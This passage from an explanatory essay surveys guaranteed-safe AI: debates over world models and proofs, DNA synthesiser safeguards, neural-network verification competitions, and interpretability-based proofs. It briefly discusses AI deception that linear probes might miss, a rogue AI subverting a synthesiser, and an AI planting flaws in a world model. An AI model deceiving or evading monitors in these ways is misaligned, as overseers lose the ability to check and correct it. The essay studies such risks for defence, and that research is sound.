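This bound is weaker than one in a billion, but it doesn't depend on who the customers are. Ammann reports that the research programme Safeguarded AI was funding work on a modelling language that can express both kinds of uncertainty.

An attacker may also be able to influence events that seem random. In the discussion of *Worldview and Projects*, Omohundro cites Rowhammer, an attack that reads a computer's memory in patterns that change data in neighbouring rows. Someone who can run such a program on the synthesiser could make it skip checks deliberately, so the chance of a skipped check is no longer one in a million. Omohundro concludes that a model has to include ways an adversary could break its assumptions, even a supplier weakening steel beams during manufacture.

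A proof can fail for a safe machine because the model is too cautious. If the engineer knows only that the heater adds at most 10 degrees a second, the calculation allows 57 °C and the proof fails. Bounds can also widen because of how people calculate them. Omohundro's example is x − x, where x is between 0 and 1. The answer is always 0, but a method that treats the two x's as unrelated gives a range from −1 to 1. Splitting the original range into ten pieces narrows the answer to between −0.1 and 0.1, but takes ten times the work. With six variables, ten pieces each would mean a million combinations. Cleverer methods keep track of how the variables are related, but somebody has to find a relation that helps.

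### When the model itself may be wrong

Suppose a proof limits the chance that a machine ever causes a catastrophe to one in a million if its world model is right. Suppose also that there is a 1% chance that the model is wrong in a way that matters. The proof doesn't cover that case, so the chance of catastrophe there could be anything up to 100%.

P(catastrophe) ≤ 0.99 × 0.000001 + 0.01 × 1 ≈ 0.01

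The overall upper bound is about 1%, ten thousand times the proved figure. The actual risk may be lower, because a machine with a faulty model may still never do any damage. Nearly all of the 1% comes from doubt about the model, so improving the proof hardly changes the bound.

| What the developer changes | Overall bound |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 1% |
| The proved bound becomes one in a billion | 1% |
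| The chance of a serious model error falls to 0.1% | 0.1% |
| A monitor catches 90% of serious model errors in time | 0.1% |
| Both the lower chance of error and the monitor | 0.01% |

A developer can make a serious error less likely by including more possibilities in the model. The heater proof would still work if the heater added up to 2.9 degrees a second, so the engineer can assume 2.9 instead of 2, and the proof will also cover a somewhat stronger heater. A monitor compares what happens with the model's predictions and switches to a safe mode when they differ. It helps only if it detects the error before the damage is done, and its 90% success rate has to hold for the errors that matter, including those an attacker chooses. A backup that relies on different assumptions can also reduce the risk.

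Someone has to estimate the 1% from experience with similar models, because the proof cannot establish it. This estimate has the same sample-size problem as red-teaming. Showing with 95% confidence that a model errs in fewer than one case in a million would take about three million independent cases without an error. For many catastrophic risks no such record can exist, so the estimate has to rest on expert judgement.

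Even some people who expect advanced AI to be extremely dangerous do not ask for proof that it is safe. *Are you saying we need provably safe AI?*, a page on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, answers "No." It argues that a proof about an AI's behaviour may not hold in practice, because people may be wrong about how the world works.

### Software proofs and Mars landings

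Andrew Dickson wrote a longer critique on this point in 2024, which Ammann considers one of the two most substantial, along with a talk by Hatfield-Dodds. Dickson first argues that proofs apply to systems of symbols, not to the physical world. The engineers who built the Perseverance rover's landing system used a formal tool to show that its software would not fail because of internal bugs. They did not prove that the rover would land safely, and a defective transistor could still have ended the mission. About half of all Mars missions have failed, and Dickson cites an analysis that attributes about a fifth of the risk to software. On those figures, perfect software would cut the failure rate only from about 50% to about 40%. Similarly, makers of self-driving cars use formal methods on approximate models but do not offer proofs that the cars will never crash.

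This is a strong objection to Tegmark's 2023 talk *Provably Safe AI*, where he wanted "the harm being impossible according to the laws of physics". It is weaker against Ammann, who agrees that every guarantee is about a model and argues that a sound overapproximation is enough for useful conclusions. Her example is a table-tennis robot that Google DeepMind trained in simulation. The contact between the ball and the soft rubber was hard to model, so the developers approximated it with three extra springs, and the robot beat most human players. She admits that nobody has proved a limit on the error of this approximation. A safety proof would need such a limit, so the robot shows only that a rough model can be good enough to win at table tennis.

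Hatfield-Dodds, commenting on Ammann's reply, called it "risible" to claim that people could build models that are both sound and precise enough to be useful. He likes her suggestion of monitoring systems while they run, but says it would be pointless for anyone who believed they had a guarantee. The arithmetic above suggests that monitoring would still be useful, because a conditional guarantee leaves the risk that the model is wrong, and monitoring is one of the few ways to reduce that risk. He is right that "guaranteed safe" is a misleading name for a system that needs monitoring for this reason.

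Dickson also doubts that anything short of near-certainty would be worth having. He writes that an estimate that a synthesiser makes a dangerous pathogen 1% of the time is much less interesting than a guarantee that it never does. Ammann answers that there are useful guarantees between certainty and a rough estimate, such as a proved upper limit on the probability that a component overheats. Such a limit need not be zero to be useful, but it has to be very small when attackers can keep trying. If each order has an independent 1% chance of getting a pathogen past the machine, an attacker who places 100 orders has a 63% chance of success. At one in a million per order, the chance after 100 orders is about one in 10,000.

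The two sides also disagree about physics. Dickson said that physics, chemistry and biology have no complete set of symbolic rules that a proof could use. Omohundro replied that the fundamental laws governing everyday life are known, citing the physicist Sean Carroll. Those laws cover energies up to about 10¹¹ electronvolts, while a chemical bond involves fewer than 10. Even if Carroll is right, nobody can calculate from these laws how a virus will affect a person. Engineers work with simpler rules for beams, fluids or circuits, which they test by experiment and trust only within certain limits. To prove something about a whole machine, someone would have to state those limits and show that the machine stays within them.

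### The machine and the organism

DNA synthesis is a good place to try this, because most ways of turning a digital design into an engineered virus require it. Transformer's *AI and synthetic DNA could be a lethal combination* reports that only 3% of AI tools for biological design had safety measures in 2025, and argues that securing synthesis would block a key path to catastrophe even if dangerous tools spread.

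Dickson argues that proving a new virus harmless would require simulating it together with a human body over several years, because there is no other way to predict its effects precisely. In 2022 researchers simulated 20 minutes in the life of a single very simple cell, made of two billion atoms. A human body has about 36 trillion cells, most of them far more complicated. Hatfield-Dodds says in the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated* that requiring synthesisers to verify that DNA is safe for humans means asking for "a thousand years of progress in microbiology". He notes that scientists don't know what much of the genetic material in the human body does.

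Omohundro answered that he and Tegmark had never proposed this. They assumed a biosafety board would list the permitted sequences, and wanted proof that a rogue AI could not make the machine print anything else. Their writing supports him, since it describes synthesisers that cannot make certain pathogens. But Dalrymple and colleagues did propose checking that the risk from a sequence stays below a conservative limit. That requires a model of disease, so the objection from biology applies to their proposal but not to Tegmark and Omohundro's.

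The rule Omohundro has in mind is easy to write: for every sequence s, if the machine prints s, then the board has signed s. "Signed" means the order carries a digital signature that, as far as cryptographers know, nobody else can forge. An engineer could prove that the software enforces this rule. With a good enough model of the hardware, the engineer could extend the proof to cover tampering, for example by designing the machine to erase its keys when its sensors detect an intrusion. But the proof doesn't involve biology, so it can't show that a signed sequence is harmless. That depends on the organism someone makes from the sequence, and the board has only its own judgement to assess it. The proof would still be correct if the board signed a dangerous sequence and the machine printed it.

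How much this achieves depends on what the machine does with a sequence that nobody has judged. The screening project SecureDNA describes synthesisers that accept a certificate listing the genomes a laboratory's biosafety committee has approved. Orders that match the certificate skip the hazard check. This helps scientists who legitimately study dangerous organisms, but other orders still go through ordinary screening, which may not recognise a new pathogen. Omohundro's machine would refuse everything unsigned, including new pathogens. It would also refuse every new sequence in honest research until the board had reviewed it, and much biological research consists of trying new sequences.

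Ammann suggests a way to judge new sequences without simulating a body. A virus can infect people only if its proteins get it into human cells. One could therefore model how each protein the virus encodes interacts with each protein on the surface of human cells, within a patch of membrane with a radius of about 100 nanometres. If no pair allows entry, the virus cannot infect a human. The test would also reject some useful gene therapies, which need to enter cells too, but it is a good example of asking an easier question whose answer errs on the side of safety.

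The test replaces a hopeless question about the organism with a very difficult one, but it is still far from a proof. Ammann says the larger screening system she builds on this idea is beyond current capabilities, and someone would have to bound the errors in the predicted interactions. Some viruses use several proteins together to enter a cell, so testing one pair at a time could miss them. The test also covers only part of what "harmless" means, because it leaves out toxins and viruses that attack crops rather than people.

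### Measuring where things start

Predicting a system's future requires knowing its present state as well as having a model of how it changes. Dickson thinks knowing the present state will be impossible for most threats from AI. He gives the example of a Google project that finished mapping about a millionth of a human brain in 2024. The work took years, and the map filled 1.4 million gigabytes.

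Ammann replies that a non-deterministic model can start from a range of states instead of an exact one. The heater proof, for example, requires the sensor to be accurate only to within a degree. Omohundro gives the example of a weight oscillating on a spring without friction. Its energy E = ½mv² + ½kx² never changes, where m is its mass, v its speed, k the stiffness of the spring and x the distance from the resting point, so the distance can never exceed √(2E/k). If the stiffness is 200 newtons per metre and the energy is at most 1 joule, the weight will always stay within 10 centimetres of its resting point, whatever its exact starting position and speed.

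Such a proof depends on finding a quantity, like energy, that keeps the system within bounds. Nobody has found one for a human body during an infection. In a chaotic system, small differences in the starting state grow until the range of possible outcomes is too wide to be useful. Ammann accepts much of this. She recommends guaranteed safe AI for well-understood fields that chaos does not dominate, such as managing electricity grids, and advises against it where the outcome depends on what particular people do.

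### Who will write the models?

AI has become much better at proving things. Tegmark's 2025 talk *Provably Safe AI* reports that success rates in automatic verification rose from 68% to 96% in a year. Dickson had already conceded that AI would help with proofs, but he thinks writing the models and specifications is harder. Human experts have put millions of hours into problems such as modelling biology without solving them. He defines AGI as AI at the level of a human expert and doubts that many more such experts would make a decisive difference. He concludes that only a superintelligence could help enough, and that by then it would be too late.

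The argument from hours is weaker than it looks because Dickson's examples depend on physical work and experiments as well as thinking. A developer that could run 100,000 copies of an expert-level AI would get ten million hours of work in just over four days, but somebody would still have to slice and scan the brain tissue, and an experiment on an infection would still take as long as the infection does. AI may therefore speed up formal modeling of things people have already measured, such as circuits and machines, far more than modeling of organisms.

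In *Worldview and Projects*, Goldhaber and Omohundro propose preparing for this with libraries of reusable specifications that can be combined, and with formal versions of the rules that mechanical, electrical and chemical engineers already follow. Ammann wants AI assistants that draft parts of a world model and look for surprising consequences, so that people can spot mistakes. She would not let AI do all of the modelling, because a system with bad intentions could build a flaw into the model that the proof relies on. Human experts would still have to read the model, which limits how fast it can grow.

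Dickson's remaining objection is that a buyer cannot tell whether the machine in front of them is the one the proof describes. In response, Ammann proposes tying the proof to the machine with cryptography and tamper-resistant hardware, but she admits that the buyer must then trust the hardware.

### Has the problem only moved?

Hatfield-Dodds complains that advocates of guaranteed safe AI have "just moved" the problem, because they still have to convince him that the world model matches reality. He would rather they spent the time asking directly which threats worry them and why. Moving the problem can be progress, as in the heater example, where whether the liquid will ever overheat becomes a question about three numbers that an engineer can measure. But a proof that "this sequence is harmless" needs a model of infection that is at least as hard to justify as the original claim.

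The talk also argues that the networks themselves are far too large to verify. Omohundro and Ammann both largely accept this for today's most capable models, and instead want guarantees about the effects of a system's outputs. The talk's other target is proposals to use AI only as a tool that writes verified software. Hatfield-Dodds doubts that such tools could compete, and points out that anyone can turn one into an agent by repeatedly asking it for the best next action and carrying out the answer. Omohundro replies that this is why dangerous equipment needs its own checks, which would apply to both tools and agents.

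One of the projects that Goldhaber and Omohundro suggested involves a much simpler physical system, a mechanical lock with a proof that nobody can pick it. Hatfield-Dodds bet $10,000 against $1,000 that it would not work, and a co-author of the guaranteed safe AI paper accepted. Hatfield-Dodds wins if, by the end of 2026, nobody has produced a verified design and at least three matching copies. If the locks exist, experts who have the design get until the end of 2027 to try to pick them. The co-author later put the chance of success below 10%, because no suitable project had started.

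Even here the parties had trouble with the specification. One commenter asked whether picking would include using a custom device that no locksmith had imagined, and another described an electronic key that uses pressure sensors to find the right shape. Omohundro answered that a security claim always refers to a stated class of attackers. He also suggested a design that would make the class easier to state. In ordinary locks, the parts that sense the shape of the key also check whether it is right, and lockpickers exploit this. If separate parts did the two jobs, and nothing an attacker could reach carried any information about the correct key, the proof would not need a list of every possible tool, though it would still need a model of how far the metal can bend.

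## Proving properties of the neural network

Although the most capable networks are still far too large to verify, people do verify much smaller ones. A network verifier is software that tries to prove statements of this form:

for every input x in a region R, the output f(x) satisfies a condition C

Here f is the function the trained network computes. R might contain every image that differs from one photograph of a stop sign by a barely visible amount, and C might require the score for "stop sign" to be higher than every other score. The verifier either proves the statement, finds a counterexample (an input in R whose output violates C), or stops without an answer.

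### A network with two units

A typical unit in a neural network multiplies each input by a fixed weight, adds up the results, and applies a simple function to the total. The most common function in verification research is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU. It leaves a positive total unchanged and replaces a negative one with zero, so ReLU(z) = max(0, z). Here is a network with two ReLU units.

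```
x1 and x2 are between -1 and 1
h1 = ReLU(x1 + x2)
h2 = ReLU(x1 - x2)
y  = h1 + h2
```

Suppose we want to prove that y is never more than 3. The simplest method, interval bound propagation, computes the smallest and largest possible value of each quantity in turn. The sum x1 + x2 is between −2 and 2, so h1 is between 0 and 2. h2 has the same range, so the method can only show that y is at most 4, and the proof fails. This bound is too loose because h1 can reach 2 only if x2 is 1, and h2 can reach 2 only if x2 is −1, so they can't both be 2 at once. Interval bound propagation misses this because it treats h1 and h2 as if they varied independently, just as it did with the two copies of x in x − x.

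Splitting the problem into two cases fixes this. If x2 is between 0 and 1, then x1 − x2 is at most 1, so h2 is at most 1 and y is at most 3. If x2 is between −1 and 0, then h1 is at most 1 and y is again at most 3. Every input belongs to at least one case, so the proof is complete.

The true maximum is 2, and proving that requires a different split. Each ReLU is either "on" and passes its total through, or "off" and outputs zero. Once we fix which units are on, the network becomes a linear formula.

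| h1 | h2 | Formula for y | Largest possible y |
|---|---|---|---|
| on | on | (x1 + x2) + (x1 − x2) = 2·x1 | 2 |
| on | off | x1 + x2 | 2 |
| off | on | x1 − x2 | 2 |
| off | off | 0 | 0 |

Better bounds can reduce the need for splitting. Instead of storing two numbers for each unit, a verifier can store a straight line that the unit's output never exceeds. If the total z is between l and u, with l negative and u positive, then ReLU(z) ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l). For both units in the example, l is −2 and u is 2, which gives ReLU(z) ≤ z/2 + 1. Adding the two bounds gives

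y ≤ (x1 + x2)/2 + 1 + (x1 − x2)/2 + 1 = x1 + 2 ≤ 3

The x2 terms cancel, and the proof succeeds without any split. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, describe how the leading verifier, α,β-CROWN, combines these ideas. It uses graphics processors to compute linear bounds, adjusts the lines to tighten the bounds, and splits the problem only where the bounds are still too loose.

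### Why the number of cases can double

A unit is undecided if its total can be either positive or negative within the region. Each undecided unit can double the number of cases, so n of them can produce 2ⁿ cases, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰ for 300 units. *Toward Scalable Verification for Safety-Critical Deep Networks* (2018) names this growth as the main limit on earlier methods. In practice, a verifier rarely has to check every case, because bounds settle many units in advance, many combinations are impossible, and a case that already satisfies C needs no further splitting.

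Networks that compute the same function can also have different numbers of undecided units. A unit that is always on outputs its total z. Replacing it with ReLU(z − 5) − ReLU(5 − z) + 5 gives the same output, but if z can fall on either side of 5, the network now has two undecided units in place of one that was always on. The tool ReluSplitter uses this general idea to make existing test problems harder without changing what the networks compute.

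Better engineering is unlikely to remove the problem completely. *Reluplex* (2017), by Guy Katz and colleagues, proves that verifying ReLU networks is NP-complete, so no known method avoids exponential time in the worst case, and most computer scientists believe that none exists.

To see why, consider the puzzle of deciding whether a set of logical clauses, such as "a or b or not c", can all be true at once. With 1 for true and 0 for false, ReLU(1 − a − b − (1 − c)) is 1 if this clause is false and 0 if it is true. A network can add up these values for all the clauses, and the total is zero exactly when the inputs solve the puzzle. A few more units can detect inputs that are neither 0 nor 1. Proving that no valid input gives a total of zero therefore proves that the puzzle has no solution, so a verifier that was always fast could quickly solve every such puzzle.

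Unlike the problems Rice's theorem covers, verifying a ReLU network is decidable, because splitting the network into cases always finishes eventually. The worst case is also a poor guide to typical ones. VNN-COMP, the annual competition for network verifiers, includes 100 random puzzles of this kind with up to 100 variables each. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports that three verifiers solved all of them.

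### The aircraft networks

The Reluplex paper tested its method on a prototype of ACAS Xu, a system that tells unmanned aircraft how to turn to avoid a collision. The prototype consists of 45 networks, each with 300 ReLUs and about 13,000 parameters (the numbers set during training). Each network takes five inputs that describe the encounter and scores five advisories. The system issues the advisory with the lowest score. One property is that "clear of conflict" must not have the lowest score when another aircraft is directly ahead and approaching. The property applies to a range of distances, angles and speeds, so a proof covers infinitely many encounters.

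Reluplex extends the simplex method, a standard algorithm for solving systems of linear constraints. It treats the input and output of each ReLU as separate variables and temporarily allows their values to be inconsistent. It then fixes the inconsistencies one at a time, and splits a ReLU into "on" and "off" cases only when the fixes keep failing. *DeepSafe* (2017) explains that this often lets the algorithm ignore many of the ReLUs, which cause most of the difficulty. Reluplex could handle networks about ten times as large as earlier methods could, but the original checks took anywhere from seconds to days, and some never finished.

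The 2025 competition used 186 combinations of network and property, with a limit of 116 seconds each. Three verifiers settled all of them, proving 139 and finding counterexamples to the other 47. About a quarter of the claims about these collision-avoidance networks were therefore false. The problem has become routine enough that MathWorks' *Verify VNN-COMP Benchmark for ACAS Xu Neural Networks Using α,β-CROWN* presents it as a worked example for users of the engineering software MATLAB.

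These proofs concern one advisory at a time. Proving that the aircraft never collide would also require a model of how they move after each advisory.

### What verifiers can handle now

VNN-COMP began in 2020. Each task consists of a network, a property and a time limit. A correct answer earns 10 points and a wrong one loses 150 points. In 2026 the organisers listed 13 tools and set 3,618 tasks with 553 networks. The following results are from some of the 2025 tasks and are for α,β-CROWN, which won in 2025 and 2026.

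| Networks | Parameters | Inputs | What the verifier tries to prove | Tasks settled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 5 | The advisory is acceptable in a class of encounters | 186 of 186 |
| Predictors of how long aircraft parts will last | 60,000–262,000 | 400–800 | The prediction responds sensibly to changes in sensor readings | 62 of 62 |
| Generators of road images, joined to a network that estimates distance | 500,000–68 million | 5 | The car in the image is about as far away as requested | 21 of 21 |
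| Simple image classifiers | 575,000–1.1 million | 784–3,072 | No image in a given set gets the wrong label | 153 of 180 |
| Larger image classifiers, for the CIFAR-100 dataset | 2.5–3.8 million | 3,072 | Small changes to an image do not change its label | 129 of 200 |

The number of parameters is a poor guide to how hard a network is to verify. The largest image generator has about 18 times as many parameters as the largest CIFAR-100 classifier but was easier to verify, presumably because only five inputs vary, each within a small range, which leaves fewer units undecided. The CIFAR-100 result understates what verifiers can do on ordinary images, because the test excluded images for which a simple method was enough.

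The largest network in the competition is VGG-16, an image classifier with 138 million parameters. Its tasks involve input changes that range from altering a single pixel to altering all 150,528 input values slightly. Most properties of image classifiers are local in this way. Proving them shows that the network treats similar images alike, but not that it recognises stop signs in general, since nobody can write down the set of all images that show a stop sign. A few tasks cover every state of a small system, such as the safety certificates for simple controllers, but the networks in those tasks have at most about 4,000 parameters and six inputs.

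Developers can also use certified training, which makes a network easier to verify. For the 2026 competition, Kaulen trained six image classifiers this way and ran α,β-CROWN on 10,000 test images for each. One of them, which sorts small photographs into ten categories, labels 83.5% of them correctly. For 66.0%, the verifier proved that the label stays correct if every colour value changes by up to 2 steps out of 255. For a network of the same design trained to withstand changes of up to 8 steps, the figures are 57.2% and 35.5%. Both networks are much less accurate than ordinary classifiers, which label well over 90% of these photographs correctly.

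Even with this training, 2,994 of the 60,000 checks were unfinished after 1,000 seconds each, and those checks alone used nearly 35 days of computing time. The allowed changes are also so small that a person could hardly see them. They are at most 2 steps, and an attacker can make a much larger change by putting a sticker on a real stop sign.

### When the verifier is wrong

Network verifiers can have bugs too. In 2025 the verifier NNV reported proofs for 190 of the 200 CIFAR-100 tasks and got the top score on them, but another verifier, α,β-CROWN, produced counterexamples for 29 of the 200. NNV left only ten tasks undecided, so at least 19 of its reported proofs conflict with a counterexample. One of NNV's methods for large networks gives only probabilistic guarantees, which may explain the conflict. The main scoring did not penalise NNV for this, but a second scoring that allowed for tiny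 rounding differences counted 19 of its answers as wrong.

Rounding can make a verifier's results unreliable even when the verifier has no bugs. The organisers found that the same input can give slightly different outputs on different hardware, so a counterexample may work on one machine and fail on another. Ladner and colleagues note that many verification algorithms assume exact real numbers, while the network runs with rounded ones, which is the same kind of mismatch as in the binary-search example. Some verifiers, such as PyRAT, account for rounding, at least when they run on ordinary processors.

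Users would not have to trust a verifier as much if it produced a certificate that a small, separate program could check, as Lean's kernel does for mathematical proofs. Kaulen and colleagues describe making such certificates compulsory as a longer-term goal for the competition. Certificates are becoming more urgent because AI now writes verifiers. Two researchers at Stony Brook University built vibecheck in two months with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. It took second place in 2026, ahead of several tools that research groups had developed over many years.

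### Attempts on language models

Language models are transformers, which use a mechanism called attention to combine information from different parts of their input. Attention multiplies varying quantities together, which is harder to bound than a ReLU. The competition includes two small vision transformers with about 70,000 parameters each. The α,β-CROWN team gave them only two or three layers because larger ones are so hard to verify, and the models classify only about 60% of images correctly.

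Another set of tasks, safeNLP, concerns questions people ask chatbots, such as whether they are talking to a robot. A language model turns each question into a list of 30 numbers, and a network with about 4,000 parameters classifies the list. The researchers reworded each question in various ways and drew the smallest box containing all the resulting lists. The verifier must prove that the small network gives every point in the box the correct label. In 2025 α,β-CROWN settled all 1,080 tasks, proving 433 and finding counterexamples for the other 647.

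Neither a counterexample nor a proof shows exactly how the classifier handles the questions themselves. A counterexample is a point in the box, and it may not correspond to any sentence. A proof doesn't cover rewordings that fall outside the box, and it takes as given the language model that produces the numbers. Still, a small verified classifier could be a useful filter in front of a larger system, as safeNLP's designers suggest.

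*BEAVER* (2025) analyzes the language model itself, but only one prompt at a time. It computes guaranteed upper and lower bounds on the probability that the reply has some property, such as not containing a person's home address. A language model writes its reply piece by piece, assigning a probability to every possible next piece at each step. BEAVER follows the possible replies as a branching tree and adds up the probabilities of those for which it has determined whether the property holds.

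Suppose a network has a 70% chance of refusing, a 20% chance of beginning its reply with "Sure", and a 10% chance of replying in some other way. The probability of a safe reply is then at least 70%. BEAVER next explores the unfinished branch with the highest probability, which is "Sure". If replies that reveal an address make up three-quarters of that branch's probability, 15% of the total is unsafe, so the probability of a safe reply is between 70% and 85%. Further steps narrow the range. The paper proves that no other order of exploration reaches a given precision in fewer runs of the network. With the same computing budget, BEAVER certified up to 7.6 times as many risky prompts as a method based on random samples.

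This is a guarantee about a real language model, and it is possible because the method doesn't require understanding the network's internal structure. But it covers only one prompt, and there are too many possible prompts to check one by one. The method also requires a program that can check whether a finished reply is acceptable.

*From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (2026) takes a more theoretical approach, showing how to relate transformers to weighted automata. These are simple machines that read text one symbol at a time and combine numbers attached to their steps into a score, and computer scientists already have methods for verifying them. The paper also gives a statistical test of whether two models produce the same distribution of text, up to some tolerance. This test could help show that a compressed copy of a model behaves like the original, but a faithful copy of an unsafe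 model would also pass.

### Size, and the missing formula

Frontier models are much larger than these networks. Developers no longer publish the sizes of their best models, but GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters in 2020, about 2,600 times as many as the largest image generator that verifiers handled in 2025. That generator was about 5,000 times larger than ACAS Xu, which verifiers handled eight years earlier, but much of this increase came from choosing questions in which very few inputs vary. People want guarantees about language models for a vast range of prompts, which makes far more units undecided.

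The other gap is that nobody has a formula for the properties people care about most. The condition on ACAS Xu compares two output scores, and "the reply contains no phone number" is also easy to write as a condition. But "the reply is honest" requires comparing what the model writes with what it takes to be true, and nobody knows how to calculate the latter from the network's internal numbers.

One could instead verify a measurable substitute for deception, such as the output of the linear probes that Seth and Sankarapu recommend. Each probe is a simple formula that reports deception when a weighted sum of the network's internal values exceeds a threshold. For a small enough network, a verifier might prove that this sum stays below the threshold for every input in some region. However, the theorem would be about the probe, so it would not rule out any kind of deception that the probe misses.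 If developers kept retraining a model until the proof succeeded, they could even make matters worse, because this might favour models whose deception the probe cannot detect.

Even with a verifier that could handle any network, someone would still have to define honesty. A formula for honesty would be valuable even if no verifier could handle a frontier model, because developers could use it to test and train their models.

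### Shorter proofs from understanding the network

Most verifiers don't use any information about what a network's units do. Mechanistic interpretability is the study of how a network's internal parts produce its behaviour. If researchers could use it to work out how a network solves its task, a proof might be able to skip most of the cases. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024), by Jason Gross and colleagues, tested this idea on transformers that read a short list of numbers and output the largest. The team trained 151 tiny one-layer models and compared 102 ways of proving that they work.

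Unlike the theorems in VNN-COMP, these give a lower bound on accuracy, the share of possible lists for which the model gives the right answer. If, for example, each list contains four numbers from 0 to 63, there are 64⁴, or about 16.8 million, possible lists. Running the model on all of them is a valid proof and gives the exact accuracy, but it is the longest proof worth considering.

Suppose researchers find that the model pays most attention to the largest number and copies it to the output. The other numbers in the list can only interfere. If the researchers can show that the interference is worst when the remaining places all hold the same number, they need to consider only the largest number, the last number and that repeated number. That leaves about 64³, or 262,000, combinations. The proof is much shorter but gives a weaker result, because it treats every list as the worst of its type.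 Some lists that the model gets right therefore count as failures, so the proven accuracy is lower than the real accuracy.

*Evaluating Explanations* (2025) describes the general method as a program V(θ, E), where θ stands for the network's weights and E for the explanation. The program returns a bound on the network's performance. The bound holds even if the explanation is wrong, but a wrong explanation will give a weak bound, so researchers can also use the method to grade explanations. Gross and colleagues found preliminary evidence that understanding a model better makes proofs shorter, and that explanations closer to the model's actual computation give tighter bounds.

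Even with these tiny models, they could do little to shorten the part of the proof about how the model turns the number it attends to into an output. The models also lacked standard components of real language models. The main obstacle was what they call compounding structureless errors. An explanation never accounts for a network's weights perfectly, and what is left over looks like random noise. A proof has to assume that this noise does as much damage as possible.

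A worst-case bound can be much larger than the typical value. Suppose a result depends on 10,000 leftover terms, each either +0.01 or −0.01. If their signs are random, they mostly cancel, and their sum will typically be around 1 in size, but a worst-case proof must allow for a sum of 100. In a network with many layers, each layer can magnify the excess from the one before, until the bound is too loose to be useful.

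*Evaluating Explanations* lists two further studies that use the method, by Wu and colleagues in 2024 and Jaburi and colleagues in 2025. Wu's team studied networks with one hidden layer that learned to combine pairs of the 120 rearrangements of five objects. Their proof ran about three times as fast as checking every input, and it guaranteed an accuracy of at least 95% for 45% of the networks they trained. Their explanation of the networks improves on earlier ones, but a threefold speedup on a problem with 14,400 inputs is very far from what a language model would need.

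A bound on accuracy also may not rule out rare disasters, which is the purpose of proof in the argument for it. A model guaranteed to be right on 99% of inputs could still give a catastrophic answer on the remaining 1%. Excluding rare disasters would require a bound extremely close to 100%, which is where loose worst-case bounds are the biggest problem.

### Estimates without a guarantee

Gross and colleagues suggest that researchers might get further by giving up worst-case guarantees and reasoning about what typically happens. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit, has pursued this approach for several years. Jacob Hilton, its vice-president of research, compared it with formal verification in a June 2024 post. Like a proof, a heuristic explanation (which ARC now usually calls a mechanistic estimate) starts from the structure of a network, but it may assume that unexplained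 parts behave like ordinary noise.

The two-unit network is a simple example of estimating from structure. If x1 and x2 are independent and equally likely to be anywhere between −1 and 1, a short calculation gives an average of 1/3 for each ReLU, and therefore 2/3 for y, without running the network. In a larger network, an exact calculation would be too long, so the estimate has to rely on approximations that could be wrong.

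ARC wants such estimates to be at least as accurate as random sampling with the same amount of computation. The overview *Heuristic explanations* names two intended uses. The first is estimating the probability of behaviour too rare to show up in tests, which red-teaming can miss, as Kaur described. The second is noticing when a network produces its output for an unusual reason. If this worked, it would help with rare and hidden failures, but it would not be formal verification, because the estimate could be wrong in a particular case without anyone noticing.

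ARC's *AlgZoo*, published in January 2026, shows how far away this is. It is a collection of networks with 8 to 1,408 parameters that perform simple tasks, such as finding the position of the second-largest number in a list. ARC's researchers studied three of them closely.

| Parameters | Length of list | Accuracy | What ARC achieved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2 | All but about 1 in 13,000 | A full explanation, far more efficient than sampling |
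| 32 | 3 | 98.5% | A more or less full explanation, about as efficient as sampling |
| 432 | 10 | 95.3% | A partial explanation, with no estimate that matches sampling |

For the smallest network, the researchers divided the possible inputs into a few regions where the network is a linear formula, and checked each region separately. Verifiers do the same kind of case analysis, and both methods become impractical for deeper networks because the number of regions grows exponentially with depth. For the 32-parameter network, the researchers used approximate symmetries to treat several regions together.

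In the 432-parameter network, the researchers had to look for units with recognisable functions. One stores approximately the largest number seen up to the previous step. Another computes ReLU(new number − old maximum), which is how much the maximum has increased. Adding the two updates the maximum. Other units compute what the maximum would be without one particular number, which helps find the second-largest. The researchers understood five of the 16 units well in this way. Most of the other 11 have many connections to one another, and the errors in the approximate descriptions add up. ARC writes that an estimate as good as sampling for this network would be "a major research breakthrough".

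Verifiers can prove properties of networks with millions of parameters, while ARC cannot explain one with 432, because the tasks are different. A verifier usually checks whether one answer can change within a small region of inputs, where most units may never switch between on and off. ARC wants to predict the network's performance on all of its inputs, for which every unit matters. Determining whether a language model might behave catastrophically is more like ARC's task, since nobody knows in advance which small region the dangerous prompt is in.

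### What this means for large models

The number of parameters is not a fundamental barrier to a proof. A language model uses a large share of its parameters for each piece of text it writes, so a proof that used each parameter a few thousand times would take about as much computation as writing a long document. But nobody knows how to find such a proof. Splitting the problem into cases can take exponentially long, and short proofs based on current explanations of the network give bounds that are too weak.

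Vibecheck suggests that AI agents can already do much of the engineering behind a good verifier. They could also search for explanations of a network, and nobody would have to trust the agents, because a program like V(θ, E) gives a valid bound whatever explanation it receives. The search can only succeed if a short proof exists. Training does not favour networks with simple explanations, and much of what a language model stores may be unrelated facts that no explanation can compress. Certified training shows that developers can train networks to be easier to verify, but that doing so may greatly reduce performance.

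ARC is betting that the structure exists. In *Returning to ARC*, its executive director calls the plan to find such explanations, and use them to detect and correct misaligned behaviour, "an ambitious bet". The 432-parameter network is an easy way to follow ARC's progress. ARC considers full understanding of the AlgZoo models practically a prerequisite for fully understanding language models, which can easily perform the same tasks. Until someone fully understands a language model, a developer who wants a theorem about an AI system will have to prove it about the small networks and ordinary software around the language model, or about the actions the model takes.

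## Checking each action instead of the network

A proof about an action holds regardless of what produced the action. The network therefore doesn't have to be verified or trusted, as long as a component called a gatekeeper blocks any proposed action that lacks evidence of meeting the specification. Engineers used this idea long before anyone applied it to language models, and it works for tasks as simple as sorting a list.

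### An unproved program with a proved one behind it

Sha's *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns* gives the example of engineers who have proved a slow sorting program correct but cannot verify a faster, more complicated one. They can still use the fast program, but they allow it only to rearrange the items in the list, not to add, delete or change any. When it finishes, a checker reads through the result once to confirm that it is in order. If it isn't, or if the fast program takes too long, the slow program sorts the list instead. The final result is always correct, and would be even if a person did the fast program's job by hand.

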